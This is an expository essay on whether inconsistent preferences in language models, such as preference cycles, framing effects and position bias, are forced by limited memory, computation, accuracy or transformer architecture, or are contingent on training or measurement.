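# Inconsistent Preferences in Language Models: Which Come from Limited Resources and Which from Training

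## What preference incoherence is and what it would mean for limits to force it

A language model is a program that continues text. People now use these models to make decisions as well as to write. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mentions negotiation, lending and household saving among those decisions. A model's preferences are incoherent when its choices are inconsistent with each other. For example, it may prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. It may also change its choice when someone rewords or reorders the options.

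A language model's preferences may be inconsistent for two main reasons. Limits on computation, memory or the amount of text a model can read may force inconsistency on any chooser that works under them. Or the inconsistency may be an accident of training, which different training would have avoided without any drawback. Sometimes neither explanation is right, because the way the questions were asked produced the inconsistency.

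### One train journey, three prompts

Most of the evidence comes from forced-choice prompts, which make the model pick one of two options. For example, a prompt might list a slow train (€40, five hours) as option A and a fast train (€70, three hours) as option B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. Answers can vary from run to run, so a researcher sends the prompt many times and counts how often the model picks each option. If it picks the fast train in 70 runs out of 100, the fast train's win rate is 70%. "The model prefers the fast train" means that the fast train's win rate is above 50%, and implies nothing about feelings.

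Now the researcher swaps the options, so that the fast train comes first. Nothing that matters to the traveller has changed. If the fast train's win rate drops to 45%, the model shows an order effect, also called position bias.

A third prompt keeps the original order but rewords the price as €70 with a €30 discount on the slow train. The traveller pays the same as before, so if the choice changes, that is a framing effect. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study in which 18% of respondents chose radiation over surgery for lung cancer when the statistics were given as numbers of survivors, and 44% did when the same statistics were given as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

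Salant and Rubinstein (2008) formalize this in *(A, f)*. They write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is a frame, meaning information that affects the choice but that a rational assessment would ignore. A framing effect occurs when c(A, f) and c(A, g) differ. They count the order of a list as one kind of frame. They also warn that information relevant to the decision is not a frame, which applies to many experiments on models. If "discount" suggests to a reader that the slow train usually costs more and that the offer will soon end, then the third prompt has added a fact, and a different choice may be sensible.

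Testing transitivity requires a third option, such as a middle train that costs €55 and takes four hours. The model then chooses between the trains in each of the three pairs. It might pick the slow train over the middle one because saving an hour is not worth €15, and the middle train over the fast one for the same reason. Transitivity then requires it to pick the slow train over the fast one. If it picks the fast train instead, perhaps because two hours is a lot of time, it has a preference cycle. Tversky and Kahneman point out that transitivity holds whenever a chooser can give each option a value that does not depend on the other options available.

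A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

### Why a cycle counts as a fault

A chooser with the cycle above prefers slow over middle, middle over fast, and fast over slow. If it holds a slow ticket, it will pay a euro to swap it for a fast one, another euro to swap fast for middle, and a third to swap middle for slow. It then has the ticket it started with and three euros less, and it can repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

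In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson grants that a chooser who foresees the whole series of offers would stop partway, which defeats the simple version, and then rearranges the offers so that payment comes first. The seller offers to go away for a euro. If the chooser refuses, the seller offers the middle ticket in exchange for the slow one, and if the chooser refuses that too, the fast ticket. The chooser reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take fast over slow. Refusing the middle ticket would therefore leave it with the fast one, so it would take the middle ticket. At the start, then, it must choose between the slow ticket minus a euro and the middle ticket. As long as it prefers slow by more than a euro, it pays to keep a ticket that it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

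This argument is specifically against cycles. People often make the much broader claim that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that another available strategy beats. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no theorem shows this.

### How a model arrives at a letter

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the input through the network's layers once and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest forced choice, the model answers with a single token from a single pass. The amount of computation in that pass depends on the size of the network and the length of the input, not on how hard the question is.

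The sampling temperature, τ, sets how much chance enters when the program turns scores into an answer. If the letters A and B have scores a and b, and all other tokens are negligible, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/τ)).

When A's score is one unit higher than B's, the model chooses A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is exactly the random utility model of economics, in which a chooser adds a random shock to each option's value and takes the option with the larger total.

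Variation between runs is not incoherence in itself. If each train had one fixed score, the win rates could never form a cycle, because the scores would put the trains in a single order. But a model has no fixed score for the fast train. It computes the score of the answer letter from the whole prompt, so changes in the rival option, the order or the wording can make its choices inconsistent.

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Reasoning tokens are text that a model generates before it answers. Generating each one takes another forward pass, and later passes can use the earlier tokens as input, so reasoning tokens give the model both more computation and a place to store intermediate results.

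Pretraining produces a base model by training the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is any later training, including instruction tuning, learning from feedback and training for reasoning. Both change the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training normally doesn't change the network's size, so a forward pass takes the same amount of computation as before. This makes it possible to test whether limits or training cause incoherent preferences.

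### Bounded optimality and the definition of "forced"

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) set out to define rational behaviour for machines that need time to compute. A perfectly rational agent picks the best action in every situation, which usually no program can do. Their example is tournament chess on an ordinary computer. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but it would lose on time. Finding the best move is therefore computable but not feasible within the time limit.

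They therefore compare programs rather than actions. The comparison takes a machine M, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores outcomes. V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program l running on M in E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. Any real machine has at least one bounded-optimal program, because only finitely many different programs can fit on it.

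For a given M and E, let Vmax be the highest achievable score. An inconsistency is *resource-forced* if every program that reaches Vmax shows it, and *contingent* if at least one program reaches Vmax without it. For a language model, M is the network's architecture and size, its context window, and its allowance of reasoning tokens, and each setting of the weights is a program.

A toy case shows how much depends on the budget. A program choosing for a traveller is offered two tickets, one at a time. It must take the first or pass before seeing the second, and it cannot go back. Each ticket's value to the traveller is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best rule is to take the first ticket if it is worth more than 0.5 and otherwise take the second, which earns 0.625 on average. This rule produces an order effect. If the tickets are worth 0.6 and 0.9, the traveller gets whichever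 comes first. The rule is close to one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, in which a chooser goes down a list and stops at the first option above a threshold.

A program with this budget cannot avoid the order effect without using chance. It either takes or passes each ticket on sight, so it treats at least two of any three tickets the same way, and the order decides between those two. If the program can toss a coin, it can avoid the effect by ignoring the tickets and choosing at random, which gives the same win rates in both orders but earns only 0.5. The order effect is then avoidable but still resource-forced, because every program with this budget that earns 0.625 has it. With enough memory to hold one ticket while looking at the other, a program can take the better of the two, which earns 0.667 and removes the order effect.

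Calling an inconsistency "forced" therefore has a definite meaning only once the budget and the environment are specified. An inconsistency is forced if every procedure within the budget that avoids it performs worse than the best one that doesn't. This is a weaker claim than that the inconsistency cannot be avoided at all, which would have to hold for every program within the budget, including the bad ones. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) presents a computational model of human choice in which intransitive choices improve accuracy when internal noise corrupts the decision. This is evidence that preference cycles can be useful, but showing that they are forced would require a proof that no other procedure with the same noise does as well without them.

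A limit can also cause an inconsistency without forcing it. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the cups taste the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences form a cycle, partly because the drinker's palate is limited. But the drinker could count the lumps, settle on an order of the three cups and keep to it. Whether keeping to that order would mean choosing worse depends on what makes a cup good.

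In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the utility function comes from outside the agent. This matters more for preferences than for chess, where the rules determine who won. For a choice between trains, someone has to supply the utility function, perhaps the traveller. A model that always picked the option earliest in the alphabet would have perfectly transitive preferences with almost no computation. Limited resources are therefore a serious explanation for cyclic preferences only when the chooser has to be both coherent and right about something difficult.

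Bounded optimality is also a difficult goal, according to the computer scientist Sanmay Das, because it is not obvious which problems an agent should expect to face, and finding the best program for them is usually intractable. Psychologists have still used the idea widely. Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2019) uses it to reconcile people's impressive cognitive skills with their apparent irrationality. The paper uses the assumption of optimality to search among possible mechanisms, so fitting a bias to such an account does not prove that the bias is unavoidable.

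### Inconsistency that the measurement makes

A forced choice doesn't include an option for indifference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a car or 3,000 dollars, and it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. This order effect disappeared when they changed the sum, as the model took 10,000 dollars over the car in both orders and the car over 1,000 dollars in both orders. They conclude that always answering "A" is a learned way to express indifference. In support, they show that averaging over the two orders makes a model's choices much easier to predict from a single scale of values.

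The averaging result also fits a more mundane explanation, in which a constant bias towards "A" determines the choice only when the options are nearly tied. Under either explanation, a format that allowed ties might remove much of the apparent inconsistency.

Pooling runs can also create cycles. Suppose that a model ranks the trains slow, middle, fast in a third of its runs; middle, fast, slow in another third; and fast, slow, middle in the rest. Every run is transitive, but across the pooled runs slow beats middle, middle beats fast, and fast beats slow, each in two thirds of the runs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that something like this explains part of the inconsistency in models' pooled choices. If so, two travellers could still get different advice from different runs, but no single run would contain a cycle.

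### What each hypothesis predicts

| Source of the inconsistency | Retrain at the same size and computation | Allow more computation, memory or context | Change the way of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource-forced | Stays, unless the model chooses worse | Can disappear | Stays, if the new format poses an equally hard problem |
| Contingent | Can disappear at no cost | May stay | May stay |
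| Measurement-made | May stay while the format does | May stay | Disappears under a suitable format |

Retraining is the most direct way to distinguish the first two rows, but a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If retraining removes a cycle while the model stays the same size and chooses as well as before, then the cycle was not necessary at that level of performance. If the attempt fails, the training method may be at fault, since finding a good program is itself hard.

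A successful retraining experiment can show that limits do not explain the tested model's inconsistency, but it leaves open whether they would force inconsistency in a program that reaches Vmax. The definition of "forced" concerns programs that reach Vmax, and no one supposes that current models do. A model well short of Vmax may be able to lose a cycle and improve at the same time, even if the best program of its size would have to keep that cycle.

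Training can install a preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to a chosen tolerance for risk, and its choices then closely matched that target. But to show that an inconsistency is contingent, an experiment has to remove the inconsistency itself, on choices that were not in the training data, and check that the model has not started making worse choices elsewhere.

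## What theory says limited memory, computation and accuracy can force

In the two-ticket example, a chooser that could not go back could get the best average result only by letting the order of the tickets affect its choice. Economists and psychologists have proved more general results of this kind about three limits: how much a chooser can remember while going through the options, how long it can compute, and how accurately it can judge what an option is worth. These results are about people or abstract choosers, so we need to check separately whether the same limits constrain a language model.

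### Memory: going down a list

When American Airlines studied travel agents' bookings in 1981, it found that 53% were for the first flight listed and almost 92% were for a flight on the first screen. Salant (2011) starts from this example in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* and examines how limited memory relates to such order effects.

Salant models a chooser that reads a list one option at a time. Its memory has a fixed number of states, and it is always in exactly one of them. A state might mean "the best so far is the fast train". A transition rule takes the current state and the current option and gives either the next state or an instruction to stop. When the chooser stops or the list ends, an output rule picks the option. The chooser sees the current option in full, but its state is its only record of earlier ones. Computer scientists call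 this a finite automaton. Salant measures the complexity of a way of choosing by the smallest number of states needed to carry it out.

A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. It needs only one state, because all it has to remember is that it hasn't stopped yet. Reversing the list can change its choice. For example, if four options are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only 3 and 4 are good enough, it picks 3 from the list 3, 4 but picks 4 from the list 4, 3.

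A maximizer, which always picks the best option, needs three states. The starting state means it has seen nothing better than 1, the second means the best so far is 2, and the third means the best so far is 3. It needs no state for 4, because it can stop there. On the list 2, 3, 1, it moves to the second state, then to the third, and picks 3 when the list ends. On the reversed list 1, 3, 2, it stays in the starting state, moves to the third, and again picks 3. With n possible options, maximizing takes n − 1 states.

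Salant proves that every rule with fewer states than this has order effects. Suppose a rule makes the same choice from any two options in either order. It can stop immediately at one option at most, because if it stopped at both x and y, it would pick x from the list x, y and y from the list y, x. The rule also can't be in the same state after reading a first as after reading b first. If it were, and it picks a from this pair, then reading b next would lead it to pick a in both cases. It would therefore pick a from the list b, b (Salant's lists can repeat an option), which doesn't contain a. So every option, except perhaps one, needs its own state.

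The memory requirement applies to bad rules as well as good ones. Even a chooser that always takes the alphabetically first option needs n − 1 states, because it has to keep track of the earliest name so far.

The second part of the theorem is that a rule needs more than n − 1 states if it is free of order effects but doesn't follow any ranking. One of Salant's examples is a diner who politely takes the second-best dish. A chooser whose preference cycle holds in every order also follows such a rule, so it needs more memory than a consistent chooser. A shortage of states can therefore explain sensitivity to order, but not cycles that hold regardless of order.

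The loss from having too few states can be small. Suppose each list contains two different options out of the four, with every pair and order equally likely. Choosing at random earns 2.5 on average.

| States | Highest average value | Order effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.17 | Between 1 and 2, and between 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3.25 | Between 1 and 2 only, if the extra state records 3 |
| 3 | 3.33 | None |

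The order effect is resource-forced in the one-state case, even if the chooser can randomize. If it stops at each option with some probability, its win rates are the same in both orders only when the probabilities for every pair of options add up to one. With four options, that means stopping at each option half the time, which earns 2.5.

Salant also works out the best rule for a given number of states, K, when lists vary in length and each new option is drawn from the same distribution. The best rule remembers K − 1 particular options and takes anything above a threshold, which rises when it has seen a better one of those options. When the list ends, it takes the better of the last option and the one it remembers. Moving an option towards the front usually makes this rule more likely to choose it, and moving a rejected option to the end can also get it chosen. Adding an option to the list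 can leave the chooser with something worse.

When such a rule picks the same option from a pair in both orders, it picks the better one. Otherwise, its choice depends on the order. So its choices may contain a cycle if a researcher asks about each pair in only one order, but the choices in a cycle can't all stay the same when the orders are reversed.

In *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (2023), Banovetz and Oprea tested how states affect the rules people use. Their participants worked on simple bandit tasks, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the payoffs. The optimal rules were moderately complex, and most participants used simpler rules that needed fewer states and often earned less. In another condition, where the computer tracked and organised past events for them, participants dropped the simple rules and used the optimal ones.

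The experiment changed the burden on memory, so it is good evidence that this burden caused participants to use simple rules. The resulting mistakes count as forced only if those rules were the best available to participants without help, and the experiment doesn't show that they were.

### Computation: many decisions at once

Salant's model ignores the computation needed to work out what an option is worth. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) takes it into account. The chooser in this model makes several decisions whose results combine, like an investor who buys many assets and cares about total income. Each decision is a choice between small gambles, and no choice limits the others. With 30 decisions and two gambles in each, there are only 60 gambles but over a billion possible combinations.

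Camara calls choices *rational* if they always maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. He calls them *tractable* if a program can make them in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This definition is generous, because a polynomial-time program can still be too slow to use.

One shortcut is to make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This loses nothing if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision, but it can lose a lot otherwise. In one of Camara's examples, a person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each kind of fruit, she chooses whether to bet on heads or tails, and wins one piece if she is right. The same coin flip settles every bet. With two kinds of fruit, betting on heads for one and tails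 for the other guarantees her a piece. But within each decision the two bets look equally good, so if she decides separately, she may bet on heads for both and get nothing half the time.

Camara's first theorem covers cases where the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset the income comes from. It assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems can't be solved in polynomial time even though their solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Under this assumption, choices that are both rational and tractable must be those of a narrow bracketer. An investor who cares only about total income and whose choices are tractable must therefore either be risk-neutral or fail to maximise expected utility on some menus.

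The proof turns a hard puzzle into a menu of bets. The puzzle is to set variables so that as many conditions as possible hold from a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false". In the menu, each variable becomes a decision between a "true" bet and a "false" bet. One condition is then drawn at random, and a bet pays 1 if its setting makes that condition hold. Suppose the chooser, like the fruit eater, values only the largest single payout. Its expected utility is then the fraction of conditions that hold, so the best combination of bets solves the puzzle. A polynomial-time program that always found the best combination would therefore solve the puzzle in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Camara extends this argument to every utility function that treats the decisions interchangeably and is not a sum of separate terms.

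His second theorem allows decisions that are not interchangeable. Where a person lives, for example, affects how much she values petrol and snow boots. She can work out what she would buy in each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It stays tractable if the links between decisions are sparse enough, and according to the theorem, choice can be both rational and tractable only in such cases.

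### When a better chooser looks irrational

Camara then considers a chooser that has a definite objective but not enough time to maximise it exactly. The construction in his proof works as a numerical example. A wheel has 100 equal slots, and the chooser makes 98 decisions. Each decision offers a private bet, which pays 1 if the wheel stops on a slot reserved for that decision, and a common bet, which pays 1 if it stops on slot 99 or 100. The objective is the square root of the total payout.

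A narrow bracketer takes the common bet every time, because it is twice as likely to pay. It has a 2% chance of winning 98, and the square root of 98 is about 9.9, so its expected score is about 0.20. A greedy procedure makes the decisions in turn, each time choosing the bet that adds the most to the expected score, given the bets already chosen. It takes the common bet once and then the private bet 97 times, for an expected score of 0.99, the highest possible.

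The gap widens as the number of decisions grows. Camara proves that for many objectives, including this one, no rational and tractable way of choosing can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score, whereas the greedy procedure always gets at least half. But the greedy procedure's choices don't maximise expected utility for any continuous utility function, so an observer who tests for that would call the better procedure irrational.

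This irrationality need not involve a cycle. Camara points out that the greedy procedure's choices can be described by lexicographic preferences, which give each decision absolute priority over later ones. Such preferences break the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, but they still put the options in order. He also describes a procedure that runs both the greedy method and a rational one and keeps the better result. Its choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which roughly forbids picking A over B from one menu and B over A from another.

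One objection to all these results is that they concern the worst case. A program might choose perfectly on 99% of menus and poorly on the rest. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that such a program is tractable but not rational, since the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice on every menu. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the definition of "forced" used here averages over an environment. If the hard menus never come up in that environment, a program may reach the highest achievable score without any visible inconsistency.

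### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

Camara's theorems depend on different assumptions, including the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions with three alternatives each can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, with a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

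Camara's second theorem assumes a stronger, "non-uniform" version of the hypothesis, in which 3-SAT stays exponentially hard even for a program given a limited amount of advice prepared in advance for each input length. The new algorithms need no advice, so they refute this version too.

| Camara's result | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, tractable choice over interchangeable decisions is narrow bracketing | P ≠ NP | Stands if P ≠ NP, which is still unproved |
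| Without interchangeability, it is dynamic bracketing | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | Has lost its support |
| Dynamic bracketing is tractable when links are sparse | None | Stands |
| Rational, tractable choice can guarantee no fixed fraction of the best score | No polynomial-time program solves 3-SAT, even with advice of polynomial length | Stands under this assumption, with a change to the proof |

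The second theorem is still valid, but its assumption is false, so it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion, which could still be true. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes this general point about results that relied on the hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that the new algorithm is far too slow to make all NP problems subexponential. A weaker hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some positive c, has therefore not been refuted. Under a non-uniform version of it, Camara's reduction would again show that the links must be sparse, although with a looser limit.

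The result about guaranteed fractions needs a small repair, because one step of Camara's proof cites the second theorem. One of his corollaries derives a weaker form of sparseness from the assumption in the last row of the table, and that weaker form is enough to make the guaranteed fraction shrink to zero.

Fortnow described P ≠ NP as still open on 3 December 2026, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity). He believes it is true but sees no good approach to a proof.

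The refutation also makes no practical difference to choosers of any realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Accuracy: learning from a decoy

Suppose a traveller is choosing between a slow train (€40, five hours) and a fast one (€70, three hours), and a third becomes available (€45, six hours). The third train is a decoy, which costs more and takes longer than the slow train, so the traveller has no reason to take it. If its presence makes the traveller switch from the fast train to the slow one, that is a preference reversal. A traveller who knew exactly what each train was worth would gain nothing from switching.

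Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, show that the switch can be the best choice when the traveller's estimates are noisy. Their simulated chooser makes a noisy calculation of each option's expected value and noisy observations of how the options compare on each feature, such as which is cheaper. It then picks the option with the highest expected value given both. It shows the decoy effect and several other context effects found in people.

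As a simplified case, suppose that the values of options are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chooser knows nothing about A, so A's expected value is 0.5. It has a rough estimate of B that puts B's expected value at 0.6, so it prefers B. Then it sees a third option, D, and can tell that A is better than D. The larger of two such values is 0.667 on average, so A is now the better choice. A chooser that ignored D to stay consistent could expect only 0.6 instead of 0.667, so the reversal is resource-forced, given this information and environment.

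The same reversal is optimal when options arrive independently but a mistake when someone has planted D as a decoy, as experimenters usually do. Suppose a seller creates D by making a slightly worse version of A. A would then beat D however bad A was, so the comparison gives no information about A's value. A's expected value is still 0.5, and switching to it loses 0.1. The chooser also learns less from D as its own estimates become more accurate, and it learns nothing from D if they are exact.

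A forced choice between two options has no decoy, so this mechanism doesn't explain cycles among pairs. The noisy-choice model by Tsetsos and colleagues comes closer to explaining them, but it doesn't prove that cycles are unavoidable for the best chooser.

### Whether these limits bind for a language model

Memory is the easiest limit to check. Researchers have compared small and large models on choices between pairs from a list of 510 outcomes. By Salant's count, maximizing over this list takes 509 states, which 9 bits can encode. His count leaves out the ranking, which is part of the transition rule. There are 510! possible rankings, so storing one takes log₂(510!) ≈ 3,857 bits, or less than 500 bytes. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has about four million times that capacity, so a shortage of memory doesn't force cycles on this list. This doesn't settle whether the transformer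 architecture makes order effects unavoidable for some other reason.

A model's preferences have to cover outcomes that nobody has listed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 descriptions of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to rank in a table, so the model has to work out an outcome's value from its description.

Consistency still takes little computation in this situation, because any fixed scoring formula provides it. Finding a formula that gives good answers is harder. A limited budget would force cycles only if the best program within that budget did not score each option separately. This is possible because, when two options are long and similar, comparing only the points where they differ may take less computation than evaluating both in full, and a program that compares them this way can end up in a cycle if it ignores small differences.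 None of the results above proves that the best program of a given size would work this way.

Camara's limit on computation doesn't apply to ordinary forced choices. He notes that with only three alternatives, a program can evaluate each one, provided that the utility function is easy to compute, and the same is true of two. He also points out that tractability puts no constraint on a fixed, finite set of menus, since a program can memorise the answers. The 510 outcomes form 129,795 pairs, so a program could store every answer in one bit per pair. His results are more relevant when a model must make many linked decisions at once, such as choosing a whole portfolio.

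Even then, his theorems describe how running time grows as menus get longer, whereas a given model has a fixed size and a limited context window. To prove that a particular network must be inconsistent, someone would have to show that every setting of its weights is either inconsistent or makes worse choices than the best setting. Complexity theorists are a long way from such proofs. Fortnow remarks that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible set of neural network weights, along with every other efficient algorithm.

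Limited accuracy is the most plausible of the three limits for a language model, because many outcomes are hard to evaluate. But inaccurate estimates can still be consistent. If a model overrates one outcome by the same amount every time, its ranking is wrong but still transitive. A cycle requires an error that changes with the other option in the comparison, the wording or the run.

### Ties between separate sessions

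When researchers ask about each pair in a new session, the model has no access to its choices in the other sessions. Suppose three outcomes are exactly tied and the model picks from each pair at random. Of the eight equally likely combinations of answers, six are rankings and two are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will show a cycle.

These cycles are contingent, because a fixed tie-break rule avoids them even when the sessions are isolated. If the model always picks the tied outcome that comes first in the alphabet, its answers agree across sessions without any communication. The rule never makes the model pick a worse outcome, because tied outcomes are equally good.

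To prevent cycles, the tie-break has to depend on the outcomes themselves. GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" when it had no clear preference is also a fixed rule, but it depends on the order in which the options are listed. If a researcher asks about x or y, then y or z, then z or x, this rule gives x, y and z in turn, which is a cycle.

Even if x and y are too close to call, and so are y and z, x may still be clearly better than z, as in Gustafsson's example of the coffee drinker and lumps of sugar. This can't happen with exact ties. Breaking near-ties by a rule such as alphabetical order could therefore create a cycle. If x is named "walnut", y "pear" and z "apple", the rule picks y over x and z over y, while the model clearly prefers x to z. The model can avoid the cycle by giving each outcome one fixed score and always choosing the higher score, even when the difference is tiny. This doesn't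 make its choices any worse on average, as long as the score is at least as good a guide as a coin toss in close cases.

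## Whether the transformer architecture makes order effects and anchoring unavoidable

In Salant's model, order effects arise because the chooser forgets options it has passed. A language model making a forced choice doesn't have this problem, since both options stay in the prompt while it computes the answer. However, nearly all language models are transformers, and a standard transformer has to process the first option without any information about the second. Wu, Guo and Yiu argue in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) that this restriction makes primacy and anchoring mathematically inevitable. Primacy is an advantage for whatever comes first, and anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number in the prompt on an estimate.

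### Causal masking

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights are positive, add up to one, and depend on what the tokens contain. Causal masking sets the weight on every later token to zero. Without the mask, a network being trained to predict the next token could copy that token from the input.

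Suppose a prompt lists a slow train and then a fast train. The hidden states for the fast train can include a comparison with the slow one, but not the other way round. The model computes its answer from the last token, which can draw on both. Swapping the trains changes the computation, so the answer may change too. Positional encodings, which mark each token's position, are another source of order effects.

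The mask can favour early tokens. Suppose four tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token has drawn 25% of its information from each of the four. After two layers, the shares are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from first token to last, because the second and third tokens now pass on what they drew from the first. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows that in a long prompt, after H such layers, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through is proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1). Influence is therefore uniform with one layer and becomes more concentrated at the beginning with each added layer.

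### The proof that primacy is inevitable

The primacy theorem has three assumptions: attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one; the network has a causal mask; and the network's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens. If these hold, then for at least one input, reordering the tokens changes the probability of some output.

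The proof starts from the claim that the total attention a position receives from all tokens always falls from one position to the next. This is true when attention is even. In one layer with four tokens, for example, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 and the last receives 0.25. But in general, the proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared. Suppose there are three tokens, the second puts 90% of its attention on itself and 10% on the first, and the third puts 80% on the second and 10% each on the first and itself. The second position then receives 1.7 and the first only 1.2.

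A token can also receive more attention without having more influence on the answer. In a single layer where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first of four tokens receives about eight times as much total attention as the last, but each of the four contributes 25% to the hidden state that determines the answer.

The theorem's conclusion holds despite these problems because it follows almost directly from the third assumption. Any useful model's output must depend on the position of words, because the model has to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". But this doesn't imply that its choice between two trains changes when someone lists them in the opposite order.

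Even where there is an order effect, the theorem doesn't establish its size or which option benefits. The paper's definition of primacy covers any change in probability, so a model that favours the last option also counts as showing primacy. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined models that judge pairs of summaries. In 908 cases where Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent between the two orders, it picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one.

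The size of the effect varies just as much. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when judges saw every pair in both orders. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A small gap can hide reversals that cancel out, so the share of pairs with a reversal is a stricter measure. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found reversals in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language-model judges it tested. Models with a causal mask can evidently differ widely in how biased they are.

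### How the mask and training combine

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a causally masked network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. They also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match equally likely to be in any position. Adding layers shifted the networks towards earlier items, whichever positional encoding they used. This is good evidence that the mask contributes to position bias, because the training data contained no such bias.

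Real models don't collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) explains this by residual connections, which carry each token's hidden state forward from layer to layer and so preserve the influence of recent tokens. The theory usually predicts that the beginning and end of a text matter more than the middle. Across ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, the average distance between the predicted and measured patterns was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 when the theory left out residual connections. The measurements concern the influence of ordinary text on the next token, so they don't show how much a choice between options would shift.

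Order effects also depend on training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained networks from scratch on lists of 64 items. Networks trained to recall the whole list started from its beginning, those trained to recall only the last few items did best near the end, and GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks did worst in the middle. T5, which processes its input without a causal mask, learned to recall whole lists with no preference for the beginning. Primacy in this experiment therefore required both a task that encouraged it and a network that processes its input in one direction.

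*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) studied models that search for relevant passages. These retrievers favoured early, middle or late evidence depending on where it had appeared in training. Spreading the evidence evenly across positions in the training data produced a flatter pattern and the best average results, including for a retriever built on Qwen3-0.6B, a causally masked model. This counts against a large unavoidable bias but can't rule out a tiny one, because a flatter pattern may not be completely flat.

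The direction of the bias also differs between causally masked models of the same family. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the better of two responses. Qwen-1.5-4B was right 30% of the time when the better response came first and 77% when it came second. For the 110B model, the figures were 87% and 76%.

### The proof that anchoring is inevitable

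According to the anchoring theorem, when an anchor comes before a question in a prompt, the answer must carry at least a certain amount of information about the anchor. The proof starts from the fact that the question's tokens attend to the anchor to some degree, so information about it enters their hidden states. The next step is to infer that the answer carries this information too.

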